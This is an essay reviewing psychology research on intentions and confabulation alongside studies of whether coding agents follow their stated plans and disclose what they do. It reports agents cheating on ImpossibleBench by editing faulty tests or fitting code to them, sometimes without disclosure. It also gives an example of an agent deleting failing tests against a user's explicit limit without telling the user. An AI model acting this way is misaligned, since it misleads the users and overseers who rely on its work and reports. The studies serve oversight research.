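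People's own sense of control is a less reliable guide. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Hagger found that perceived control affected how well intentions predicted health behaviour, but the effect varied substantially between studies and Hagger could not explain why. The effect may vary because people misjudge how difficult a behaviour will be.

When someone often does the same thing in the same setting, it can become a habit that the setting triggers without any new decision. Webb and Sheeran found that changing people's intentions had less effect on their behaviour under these conditions. But some experience makes intentions more stable, and so better predictors of behaviour. Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that intentions predict behaviour best when people have moderate experience of it, and less well when they have little or when the behaviour has become automatic.

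### How plans and questions change behaviour

Some statements of intent make the behaviour more likely. The best-studied example is the if-then plan, or implementation intention, which links a situation to a response. Someone whose goal is to exercise more might plan, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, then I will go straight to the gym." Gollwitzer and Oettingen report a meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants, in which forming such plans improved performance by 0.65 standard deviations over forming an intention alone.

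According to Sheeran and Webb, planning makes the situation easier to recognise when it arises and strongly associates it with the response. The person can then act with little deliberation, much as they would from habit. This helps prevent forgetting and missed opportunities, which a stronger intention alone may not do. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) reports average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 across 642 tests, depending on the type of outcome. The effects were larger when people used the if-then format, were highly motivated and rehearsed the plan.

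A specific plan can therefore match behaviour well both because it is easier to compare with a specific act and because it makes that act more likely. A high match rate alone can't distinguish between these reasons.

Asking people about their intentions can change what they do. Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect and have reported it for purchases, blood donation and other behaviours, but they have not settled how it works. Conner and Norman cite studies of sports centre use and cervical screening in which asking people about the regret they might feel changed how well their intentions predicted their later behaviour.

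Asking people what they intend to do can change what they do, which is a form of *reactivity*. If a survey prompts some people to exercise who would otherwise have stayed at home, their stated intentions will look more accurate than they would have been if nobody had asked. Researchers can measure the effect by leaving a randomly chosen group unasked and comparing how often each group acts.

"I intend to finish by Friday" states a plan, while "I will probably finish by Friday" is a forecast that can allow for likely obstacles. In theory, forecasts should predict difficult behaviour better than stated intentions do. The National Cancer Institute describes the evidence as mixed, partly because people are poor at anticipating obstacles and often give similar answers when asked what they intend to do and what they will probably do.

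### Predictions for agents that announce plans

The human evidence suggests that an agent's specific statements should predict its behaviour better than its vague ones. For example, a coding agent's statement that it will make one function in `parser.py` accept an empty last field should predict the diff better than a promise to "clean up the related code".

An agent's statement just before an edit should predict the edit more accurately than a plan made, say, 40 tool calls earlier, especially if the agent has seen new test results in between. But unlike a person, who may forget a plan, the agent normally still has it in its input, so the number of steps may matter less than whether the agent has revised the plan or the harness has condensed it.

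Agents should also be better at predicting actions they control. An agent can usually add a test file if it says it will. Whether the test suite passes depends on code the agent may not have read, and some changes need a user's approval. Plans with many dependent steps should fail more often than one-step plans.

When an agent announces a habitual edit, one that it almost always makes, such as adding a test, the announcement should be accurate but add little to the observer baseline.

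All of these predictions could hold even if the plan doesn't cause the edit. To test whether the plan causes the edit, researchers would need to change the plan at random and measure how much the behaviour changes, as Webb and Sheeran's experiments did with people. They would also need runs in which nobody asks for a plan, in case asking for one changes the code the agent writes.

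## What agents do after stating an intent or receiving a plan

The human studies suggest that a statement predicts behaviour best when it is specific and comes shortly before the act. The most direct test on coding agents meets both conditions. It uses EPISTEME, the harness by Bobadilla and colleagues that requires agents to give a type and a reason for every shell command. The test compares the declared type with what the command did to the project's files.

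### Declared types and observed effects

The model chooses from seven types, and the effects of a command can prove most of them false.

| Declared type | Meaning | Effect that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Observing the project to understand it | Any changed file |
| `test-hypothesis` | An experiment to confirm or refute a belief | Any changed file |
| `verify` | Rerunning a known check on finished work | Any changed file |
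| `setup` | Preparing the environment | None described |
| `change-state` | A lasting change that is part of the result | None described |
| `revert` | Undoing an earlier change | Touching a file that no earlier `change-state` call had changed |
| `cleanup` | Removing the agent's temporary files | Creating or modifying a file, or deleting one the agent didn't create |

Suppose a model declares `test-hypothesis` and runs `sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py`, which comments out line 22 of a test file and disables whatever that line was checking. The harness compares the files before and after the call and records a contradiction because one has changed. It also records a warning because the command contains an editing operation. A warning alone doesn't prove that a file changed, since a command like `rm` changes nothing if the file it is meant to delete doesn't exist.

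The researchers ran two open-weight models on 206 tasks with faulty tests from the ImpossibleBench benchmark. In half of the tasks, one test expects a wrong value, and in the other half, two tests expect different values for the same input. The right response is to report the faulty test. A model can cheat by changing the tests or by tailoring its code to them, and simple rules can detect both without using any prose the model wrote.

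| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Cheating disclosed in a stated reason | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Declared type contradicted by effects | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Two people judged whether each reason disclosed the cheating, and they agreed on 46 of the 49 runs before discussing the rest. The three contradicted runs are among the 44 whose reasons disclosed the cheating, so comparing types with effects revealed no additional cheating. In three of the five undisclosed runs, the model edited a test and gave a reason that described only the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, it gave a general reason for changing the code.

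Most of the cheating involved no declared type that could have been false, so finding only three contradictions in 49 runs doesn't show that the declared types were nearly always true. The harness requires the model to declare a type only for shell commands. When the model edits a file through the harness's own editing tools, the harness assigns `change-state` automatically and requires only a reason. In all 33 runs in which a model tailored its code to the tests, it did so with these tools. In the other 16 runs, a model changed the tests, and the checker could have contradicted it only if it had used a shell command. Across all runs, the models made 1,989 calls to the editing tools and only 98 shell calls that they declared as `change-state`, so most of what reached the diff had no declared type for the harness to check.

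The disclosure figure doesn't account for false alarms. The raters read the reasons only in runs where a model had cheated, so we don't know how many of the other 351 runs contain reasons that look like confessions. If 5% of them do, a supervisor who flagged every apparent confession would have about 18 false alarms along with the 44 true ones, and nearly 30% of the flagged runs would involve no cheating. The experiment also had no runs in which the model could act without declaring anything, so we can't tell whether requiring a declaration made the models cheat less, or cheat more openly.

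### From the next step to the whole plan

Older agents also usually did what they had just said they would do, even when the harness didn't require them to state their intent. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) judged by hand whether each action in 120 trajectories from three program-repair agents matched the thought immediately before it. The two matched in 96.3% to 98.6% of steps, depending on the agent.

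Mismatches were rare overall but more common in failed runs. For the agent OpenHands, they made up 3.5% of steps in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. In one run by another agent, RepairAgent, the model found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. It was close to the correct patch at step 6, but the run continued until step 38. Twelve of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs contained at least one mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs. The failed runs averaged 40 steps and the successful ones 22, so some of that difference must come from failed runs having more steps in which a mismatch could occur.

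An agent can act on every thought and still abandon its plan, because each new thought may depart from the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow whole plans. Three open-weight models each wrote a plan for a task and then worked in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in their input but nothing to enforce it. A program matched the planned steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed only if every step it could check appeared in the planned order, but it allowed other actions in between.

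On SWE-bench Verified, the models kept 12.1% to 25.4% of their plans. They kept 33% to 48% of plans with fewer than four steps, 13% to 26% of those with four or five, and 4% to 16% of those with six or seven. The human research would predict this pattern for tasks with many steps. As a result, the overall figures make the agents look less reliable than they are at any one step. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 25.4% of its plans, which averaged 4.6 steps. An agent that kept each step with 74% probability, independently of the others, would produce about the same result.

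The matching program's ratings are also doubtful. When the researchers compared them with two people's ratings, on simulated household tasks rather than code, Cohen's kappa was only 0.31 and 0.34. The two people agreed with each other about as little (0.35). Readers of the same trajectory can evidently disagree about whether an agent kept to its plan, so the trend with plan length is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

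Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked at plans in ordinary use. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, and found a plan and a log of actions in 2,646 of them. They reduced both to sequences of six broad action types, including reading, writing and executing, and calculated:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

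The numerator is the longest sequence of steps that the plan and the log share, allowing for other actions in between. Divergence is 0 if the whole plan appears in order and 1 if none of it does. Mean divergence was 0.357. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of what they had planned, so they carried out about 72%. This is close to the 74% per step implied by the DeepSeek result, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two studies define a step differently.

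Divergence is lenient in one respect. In the running example, the agent announced two edits and made four, so the log contains the plan's "write, write" and divergence is 0. It would also have been 0 if the agent had edited two unrelated files instead of `parser.py` and its tests. Sessions had a median of 59 actions and six planned steps, so a long log could contain much of a plan by chance.

Other errors make the agents look less consistent than they were. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' prose, and a hand check found that 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the text. An agent would carry out such a step only by chance, so some of the steps counted as abandoned are probably extraction errors, like those Wang found in the poker study. The researchers also combined two kinds of plan. Agents tend to write task lists early, in terms of the user's request, and prose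 plans later, after they have read the code. In sessions with both, the two agreed at an F1 of only 0.275, so measuring divergence from just one kind would have given a different result.

Both studies compare plans with the trajectory rather than the diff, so neither measures the follow-through or coverage of announced files. They support the prediction that a statement made just before an act is more accurate than an earlier plan. But comparing 97% of steps with 12% to 25% of plans exaggerates the difference, because a plan counts only if every step succeeds, and the plan figures come from different agents.

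### Plans that someone else wrote

Developers often put a plan in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) examined how well agents follow such plans, using 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a research harness, across four models and eight plan settings. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with new tests. The other settings removed the plan, left out a phase, added a phase, reordered the phases, or repeated the plan every five steps.

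A program labelled each action with its phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on a sample of 320 actions. The researchers then calculated three scores for each run and combined them:

- phase compliance = planned phases that appear / planned phases
- order compliance = the most phases whose first appearances follow the planned order / planned phases
- phase fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of phase that appear)
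- overall compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

A run that navigates to the bug, patches it and stops includes two of the four planned phases, so its phase compliance is 2/4, or 0.5. Those two are in the right order, but order compliance is also a fraction of the four planned phases, so it is 0.5 too. The run contains no phase from outside the plan, so phase fidelity is 4/4, or 1. Overall compliance is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, about 0.63. The table compares this run with three others.

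| Run | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four in order, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

Skipping a phase lowers the scores far more than doing the phases out of order, because a skipped phase lowers two of the three scores. Running the project's existing tests also lowers the score, although it is usually good practice. The scores don't depend on content, so a patch to the wrong file still counts as a patch.

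The agent didn't write this plan, so compliance measures how well the model follows instructions. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model can forecast its own behaviour.

The study is still useful for interpreting an agent's own plans because it includes runs with no plan. In those runs, two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, went through most of the standard phases, though GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase from the plan, both models often reproduced the bug anyway. High compliance with the standard plan may therefore partly reflect what these models do by default. If such a model listed these phases in its own plan, the plan would add little to the observer baseline.

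A model that ignores the reordered plan and works in its habitual order can still score high enough on order compliance to seem mostly obedient. The plan told models to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards. A run that keeps to the old order still has three of its four phases in sequence, so it scores 0.75. Devstral-small's successful runs averaged exactly 0.75, and Liu and colleagues report that it reproduced bugs before patching despite the instruction.

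For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug complied with the plan significantly more than runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. For GPT-5 mini, the failed runs were slightly more compliant, though the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, where it was also more likely to fail.

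### Changes that nobody announced

Scores that start from a plan give little information about changes the plan never mentioned. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on one common kind, refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or splitting a long function in two. The researchers ran a detection tool on 14,998 commits that coding agents had made to Java projects and found 51,412 refactorings.

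A commit counted as stating a refactoring intent if its message matched one of 87 patterns and the tool detected at least one refactoring in it. The 3,907 commits that met this definition contained 32,611 refactorings. The other 11,091 commits contained 18,801, or 36.6% of the total. An agent asked to fix a bug may also rename things nearby without mentioning it.

Horikawa and colleagues also conclude that agents refactor significantly more when they state an intent to, citing a Cliff's delta of 0.838, which they class as a large effect. Cliff's delta compares every commit in one group with every commit in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first commit has more refactorings, minus the share in which it has fewer.

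Almost all of this effect follows from the definition, because the researchers required every commit with a stated intent to contain at least one refactoring. The tool found refactorings in 5,789 commits altogether, which leaves only 1,882 among the 11,091 commits without a stated intent. The other 83% of those commits had none. Every commit with a stated intent therefore has more refactorings than that 83%, which contributes 0.83 to the delta. The remaining commits contribute less than 0.01. Among commits that contain refactorings, those without a stated intent average more of them (10.0 against 8.3), though a few very large commits could account for this.

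A fairer test of follow-through would take all the commits whose messages mention refactoring, including those where the tool found none, and measure how often they contain refactoring. The published comparison can't measure this because it groups commits that state an intent to refactor but contain no refactoring with commits that state no intent.

The 36.6% is better evidence of how much refactoring the messages leave out, though the true share is probably higher because the patterns include words as general as "fix", "add" and "change". A message such as "Fix crash on empty input" counts as stating a refactoring intent if the commit also renames a variable. When the researchers had a language model classify the 3,907 commits by purpose, it classified 446 as bug fixes. Agents also usually write commit messages after making the changes, so they had usually already done the refactoring they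 left out.

### Naming a problem and carrying on

An agent can also say something true about its situation and then act as if it hadn't. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied runs in which an agent names a conflict and proceeds without resolving it. In one task, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, given that nothing influences the variable U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed the arrows. The answer now formally satisfied the constraint, but the agent never investigated why the algorithm had produced them, and the run failed.

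The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 complete runs by an agent using a Qwen model and flag this pattern. Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 unflagged ones (46%). A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). Three of the flagged runs appeared as examples in Claude's instructions, but excluding them barely changes the result (92% against 46%).

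A much cruder method, counting words and phrases that often signal a conflict, such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts", did nearly as well as the judge. Runs with a high count failed 90% of the time and the rest 39%, a slightly larger gap than the one between runs the judge flagged and runs it didn't. Because the word count flagged more runs, the researchers also compared the judge's 16 flagged runs with the 16 runs that had the highest counts. Fifteen of the judge's runs had failed, compared with 14 of the high-count runs.

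The result was weaker with a second model. In 43 runs by an agent using Gemma, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged ones failed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.31). Thirteen of the 43 runs contained no reasoning text for the judge to read.

No one checked the flags against human judgements, so the judge may be detecting something other than unresolved conflicts. Hard tasks probably lead agents both to write about more problems and to fail more often. The judge also read each run to the end, and in failed runs its first flag typically came 84% of the way through, when the run may already have been going obviously badly. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that troubled reasoning accompanies failure in one model, but much weaker evidence that agents fail because they ignore what they have just said.

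### Replanning and broken commitments

All of these measures can penalise an agent for a justified change of plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that plans are resources people draw on when they act rather than programs that control the action. If that is right, departures from a plan should be common and often harmless. In the sessions they studied, divergence didn't predict whether a developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Later changes are a rough sign of quality, and divergence is a coarse measure, so the result doesn't rule out harm from particular departures.

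Changing course can help or hurt an agent. Bouzenia and Pradel describe a run in which OpenHands spent six steps reading about a single component, then broke out of this repetitive loop by turning to reproducing the reported issue. They also warn that an agent can abandon a promising line of work by switching like this.

Following a plan can also cause failures. After excluding tasks whose results varied between repeated runs, Liu and colleagues found between four and 16 bugs per model that the model fixed only when it had no plan. The standard plan told the models to reproduce the bug first. In these tasks, they wrote incorrect tests and then kept trying to patch the code to pass them. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, perhaps from memory. Over the whole benchmark, though, every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan.

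If an agent keeps revising its plan, how closely it follows the latest version is weak evidence of how well it can forecast its own work. In one version of the system tested by Oota and colleagues, the agent carried out a step, looked at the result and revised the rest of the plan if necessary. On the simulated household tasks, all three models completed 100% of their planned steps because the plan kept changing to fit what had happened, but they succeeded at only 55% to 66% of the tasks. When the same models had to follow a fixed plan, they completed 86% to 93% of the steps and succeeded at 52% to 56% of the tasks.

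A better approach is to keep both plans and look at what happened between them. In the running example, the agent announced edits to `parser.py` and its test file, then also changed `utils.py` and `config.yml`. Suppose the trajectory shows a failed test, then a message in which the agent says the fix needs a helper function in `utils.py`, then the edit. Coverage is 2/4 against the first plan and 3/4 against the revised one, and the edit to `config.yml` lowers both figures because neither plan included it. Coverage against the first plan measures how much the agent foresaw at the start, and coverage against the revised plan measures how much it announced before doing it.

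Pandya and colleagues' definition of resolving a conflict is a good way to judge whether a change of plan was justified. After naming a conflict, the agent has to gather information that could settle it, argue for one side, or revise the plan to accommodate both. The edit to `utils.py` meets this definition because a test result prompted it and the agent revised its plan first. It would not if the agent had written that the fix belonged in `parser.py` and then put it in `utils.py` without explanation. The diff could be the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to read the trajectory to tell them apart. The judgment also relies on the agent's own account of why it changed course, which may not be the real reason.

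The agent may also have made a commitment to someone else. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes two ideas of commitment in the theory of software agents. One is persistence in one's own intentions, and the other is a relation between agents. A plan the agent writes for itself involves only the first, so the agent can reasonably drop a step that turns out to be unnecessary or impossible. Once a user has approved the plan, the second applies too, and the agent may need to ask the user before changing the plan, even if it has a good reason.

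A worked example in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) keeps the user's limits separate from what the agent disclosed. A user asks for a fix to a date-parsing bug in `parser.py` and tells the agent not to touch anything outside the parser. The agent makes four kinds of change:

| Change | In relation to the request | Did the agent tell the user? |
|---|---|---|
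| Fixes the bug | Requested | Yes |
| Reformats `parser.py` and renames three helper functions | Goes further than the request | Yes |
| Adds a time zone setting to the team's automated test configuration | Outside the parser | Yes |
| Deletes two failing tests in another file | Breaks the explicit limit | No |

If the agent had announced all four changes beforehand, its follow-through and coverage would both be 100%, but the deletion and the configuration change would still break the user's instruction. The configuration change also affects everyone on the team. The renamed helpers are a milder case because they stay inside the parser and are easy to undo.

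## How people explain choices they have already made

People can usually explain readily why they bought, chose or liked something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that many of these answers come from general beliefs about what causes behaviour, so an answer can be correct even if the person never observed the mental process behind the choice. Critics have found serious faults in the experiments behind this argument, and in some recent studies people have described their own choices quite accurately.

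### Reasons drawn from general theories

Suppose someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this person has in effect asked why people enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and checked only that it fits the evening, for example that nobody they strongly disliked was there. This may feel like introspection, but anyone who knew the guest list could have given the same answer. Similarly, any programmer who read the bug report in the running example might have suggested the agent's reason for editing `parser.py`. Beliefs about why people act as they do come partly from explicit rules, such as stopping when the traffic lights change, and partly from shared assumptions or past experience. If none of these applies, people may pick a cause that seems to resemble its effect.

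The theory also predicts that people will report accurately when the real cause is easy to recall and seems likely, and when few other likely-seeming causes are present that had no influence. If a stranger hits someone and walks off, the victim will correctly say why they dislike the stranger. People should do worse when the real cause seems trivial, such as the order in which they saw several products, or when it was something that didn't happen, such as a greeting they didn't receive. Delay should also make reports less accurate, because people forget the real cause and give a stock explanation instead.

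Nisbett and Wilson's claim is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that people know much about themselves that observers don't, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They doubt only that people can observe how these combine to produce a judgement. Someone could therefore know privately what they intend to do but have only a theory about why.

One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one. All of them said this earlier cue had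 helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

A psychology professor who solved the problem reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the image may have come first and even helped, but they count it as an intermediate result, not the process that solved the problem. It is unclear what report they would accept as describing a process. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that a theory is hard to disprove if it treats correct reports as guesses that happened to fit. In 1988, Peter White also questioned their notion of "process" and warned that clear-cut tests of introspective access are hard to devise.

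### Word pairs, stockings and a story

Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies, mostly on everyday judgements. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word association task. The researchers expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, learning the pair raised the average share of target answers from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked for reasons, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

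Those answers weren't necessarily wrong. About half of the students who gave the target word after learning the pair would probably have given it anyway. For the rest, the pair may have mattered only because Tide was already familiar. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient causes, so the students may have been right to consider something else more important.

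When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably influenced them. To test whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated a ratio for each target word:

awareness ratio = people who reported an influence / (people who gave the target word after learning the pair − people who gave it without learning the pair)

The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words no one reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the cue had probably affected. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the denominator is a small difference between two small numbers. Suppose 40 students had learned a pair and 40 had not. At the average rates, eight students in the first group and four in the second would give the target word, so the estimated number influenced would be four. If four students reported an influence,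 the ratio would be 100%. If by chance only six students in the first group had given the target word, and four still reported an influence, the ratio would be 200%.

In the best-known of these studies, researchers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position unprompted, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also found a bias toward the one on the far right.

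Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. Smith and Miller objected that each participant in such experiments experiences only one condition, while the researcher detects an influence by comparing many people. A shopper who picked the stockings on the far right could not know what they would have picked from a different arrangement. Even with no position effect, about a quarter of shoppers would have chosen that pair, so some of the denials were probably true.

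Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), questioned whether the shoppers were responding to position. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the best so far, they would choose the last pair most often. Each decision would depend on a comparison, and position would matter only because it set the order. A shopper who said the right-hand pair felt softer would be wrong about the stockings, but might be correctly reporting the impression that decided the choice.

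People also credited causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the story's emotional impact. But their average rating of that impact differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale from the rating given by students who hadn't read it. Those students, when asked to predict the passage's effect, gave about the same answer as its readers, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of what makes a story moving.

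Smith and Miller also criticised the reliance on group averages, which can hide effects that differ from person to person. Such differences are unlikely to explain this result. If the passage had raised the impact for 86% of readers, it would have had to lower it about six times as much for the other 14% to leave the average unchanged. Two other explanations are more plausible. Asking about one passage may suggest to readers that it mattered, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. The scale may also have left little room for an increase, because a story about a drowned baby is upsetting with or without the passage.

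Not everyone made these errors. Ninety students watched a film, some with a power saw running outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% of those who saw the blurred film said the same about the focus.

Nisbett and Wilson say they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they report that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter, so their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes it less likely that they rigged the selection, but a handful of situations can't show how often people's everyday explanations are wrong.

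### What a fair test of awareness requires

A correct report can come from a good general theory rather than from awareness. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed accepting a report as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than the guesses of observers who had only a general description of the situation. This standard is a version of the observer baseline. In their experiment on judging a job applicant, participants did no better than such observers.

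Newell and Shanks were concerned about the opposite error, in which researchers ask about an influence badly and then conclude that people are unaware of it. They set out four criteria for a fair test and argued that many supposed demonstrations of unconscious influence fail at least one.

| Criterion | What it requires | How it applies to these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the behaviour shouldn't affect the report | Embarrassment may have stopped shoppers from admitting that position mattered |
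| Relevance | The question should be about the information that drove the choice | Shoppers may have responded to comparisons between stockings, not to position |
| Immediacy | People should report during the choice or as soon as possible after it | Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked within seconds or minutes |
| Sensitivity | Conditions should make it as easy as possible to recall and report what one knows | An open question about reasons may miss an influence that a person could recognise |

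Timing was also central to Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's reply to Nisbett and Wilson. Sensitivity is the hardest criterion to meet without creating new problems, because a leading question can suggest an explanation that the person didn't already have. In the word-pair study, for example, some of the students who accepted the suggested influence may have done so only because it sounded plausible.

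### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could detect errors only by comparing groups. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect them in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the rejected one.

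Participants showed signs of noticing the swap in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%), or no more than 26% when swaps they identified afterwards are included. People with unlimited time noticed more often than those given two or five seconds, but people did not notice more often when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Of the participants who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

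Some people gave reasons that can't have produced their choice, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say that they liked her dark hair. Other reasons clearly referred to the original face, as when someone mentioned a smile but the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. Some reasons, such as liking the woman's face, could have applied to either photograph.

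Raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain the explanations were. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

This result shows that style is a poor guide to accuracy, because a true explanation and an invented one can be equally detailed and confident. It doesn't show how many of the ordinary explanations were false. Johansson and colleagues suggest that on a radical reading, even ordinary explanations are suspect and confabulation may be the norm, but the similarity alone doesn't establish that. The same caution about style applies to judging an agent's reasons by how specific or confident they sound.

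The basic result has held up in repeated experiments. A second study by the same team, with 80 people, found a detection rate of 27.5%. In three small computer versions, in which people chose between abstract patterns or faces, the rate ranged from 19% to 37%. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's project, which many researchers had cited but none had developed into a research programme.

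### Noticing without saying so

These studies mostly measure whether people speak up, and a participant may notice the swap but say nothing. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to say something odd was going on. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested for silent noticing more directly, using a computer instead of a card trick. Participants chose between colour photographs in one experiment and between black-and-white faces in another. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the picture they had rejected. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the pairs involved.

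| | Photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps that people identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Share of unreported swaps that people identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Share of reported swaps that people identified afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Share of other pairs that people wrongly identified | 3% | 9% |

With photographs, people identified unreported swaps almost as often as reported ones, so they had probably noticed nearly all of the unreported ones. The result for faces is less clear because people remembered faces badly, later identifying only 53% of the swaps they had definitely noticed. If they identified silently noticed swaps at the same rate, and unnoticed ones at the 9% rate for other pairs, they had noticed about 47% of the swaps they didn't report. This estimate is crude, and it may be too low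 if saying something aloud makes it easier to remember.

Ten participants in the photograph experiment never objected to a swap, but they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Because they knew they hadn't chosen the picture, their invented explanations weren't confabulations in the usual sense.

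The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils were wider after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when people didn't report the swap. This is weaker evidence than the memory test, since wider pupils might also reflect effort or a conflict the person isn't aware of. Pupil size also didn't predict which swaps people would report.

Participants in *Restoring sight* reported more than half of the swaps at the time, compared with 13% in the original 2005 experiment, but they had looked at the picture for five seconds before giving their reasons. The result therefore doesn't show that the 2005 participants noticed as many swaps. They may have noticed fewer because a card trick is harder to suspect than a computer error, or they may have been more reluctant to challenge an experimenter who had just handed them a photograph. In three experiments, *Social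 cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This fits either explanation, because an unreliable experimenter may make people readier to speak up but may also make them look more carefully.

According to Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021), choice blindness is usually described as a person sincerely giving convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make. Some participants may instead have changed their minds. If they liked the rejected picture better when they saw it again, their reasons may accurately describe the new preference. One participant in *Restoring sight* said that the two pictures were similar but that the one on display looked more vivid. Such an answer is still a poor guide to why the person made the original choice.

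### Guided recall

Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might give accurate reports if someone coached them or drew their attention to their own thinking. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tried a form of coaching in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013). They repeated the face experiment with 30 people, using the same photographs as Johansson's second study and letting people take as long as they liked to choose. After two of the three swapped choices, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the other, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

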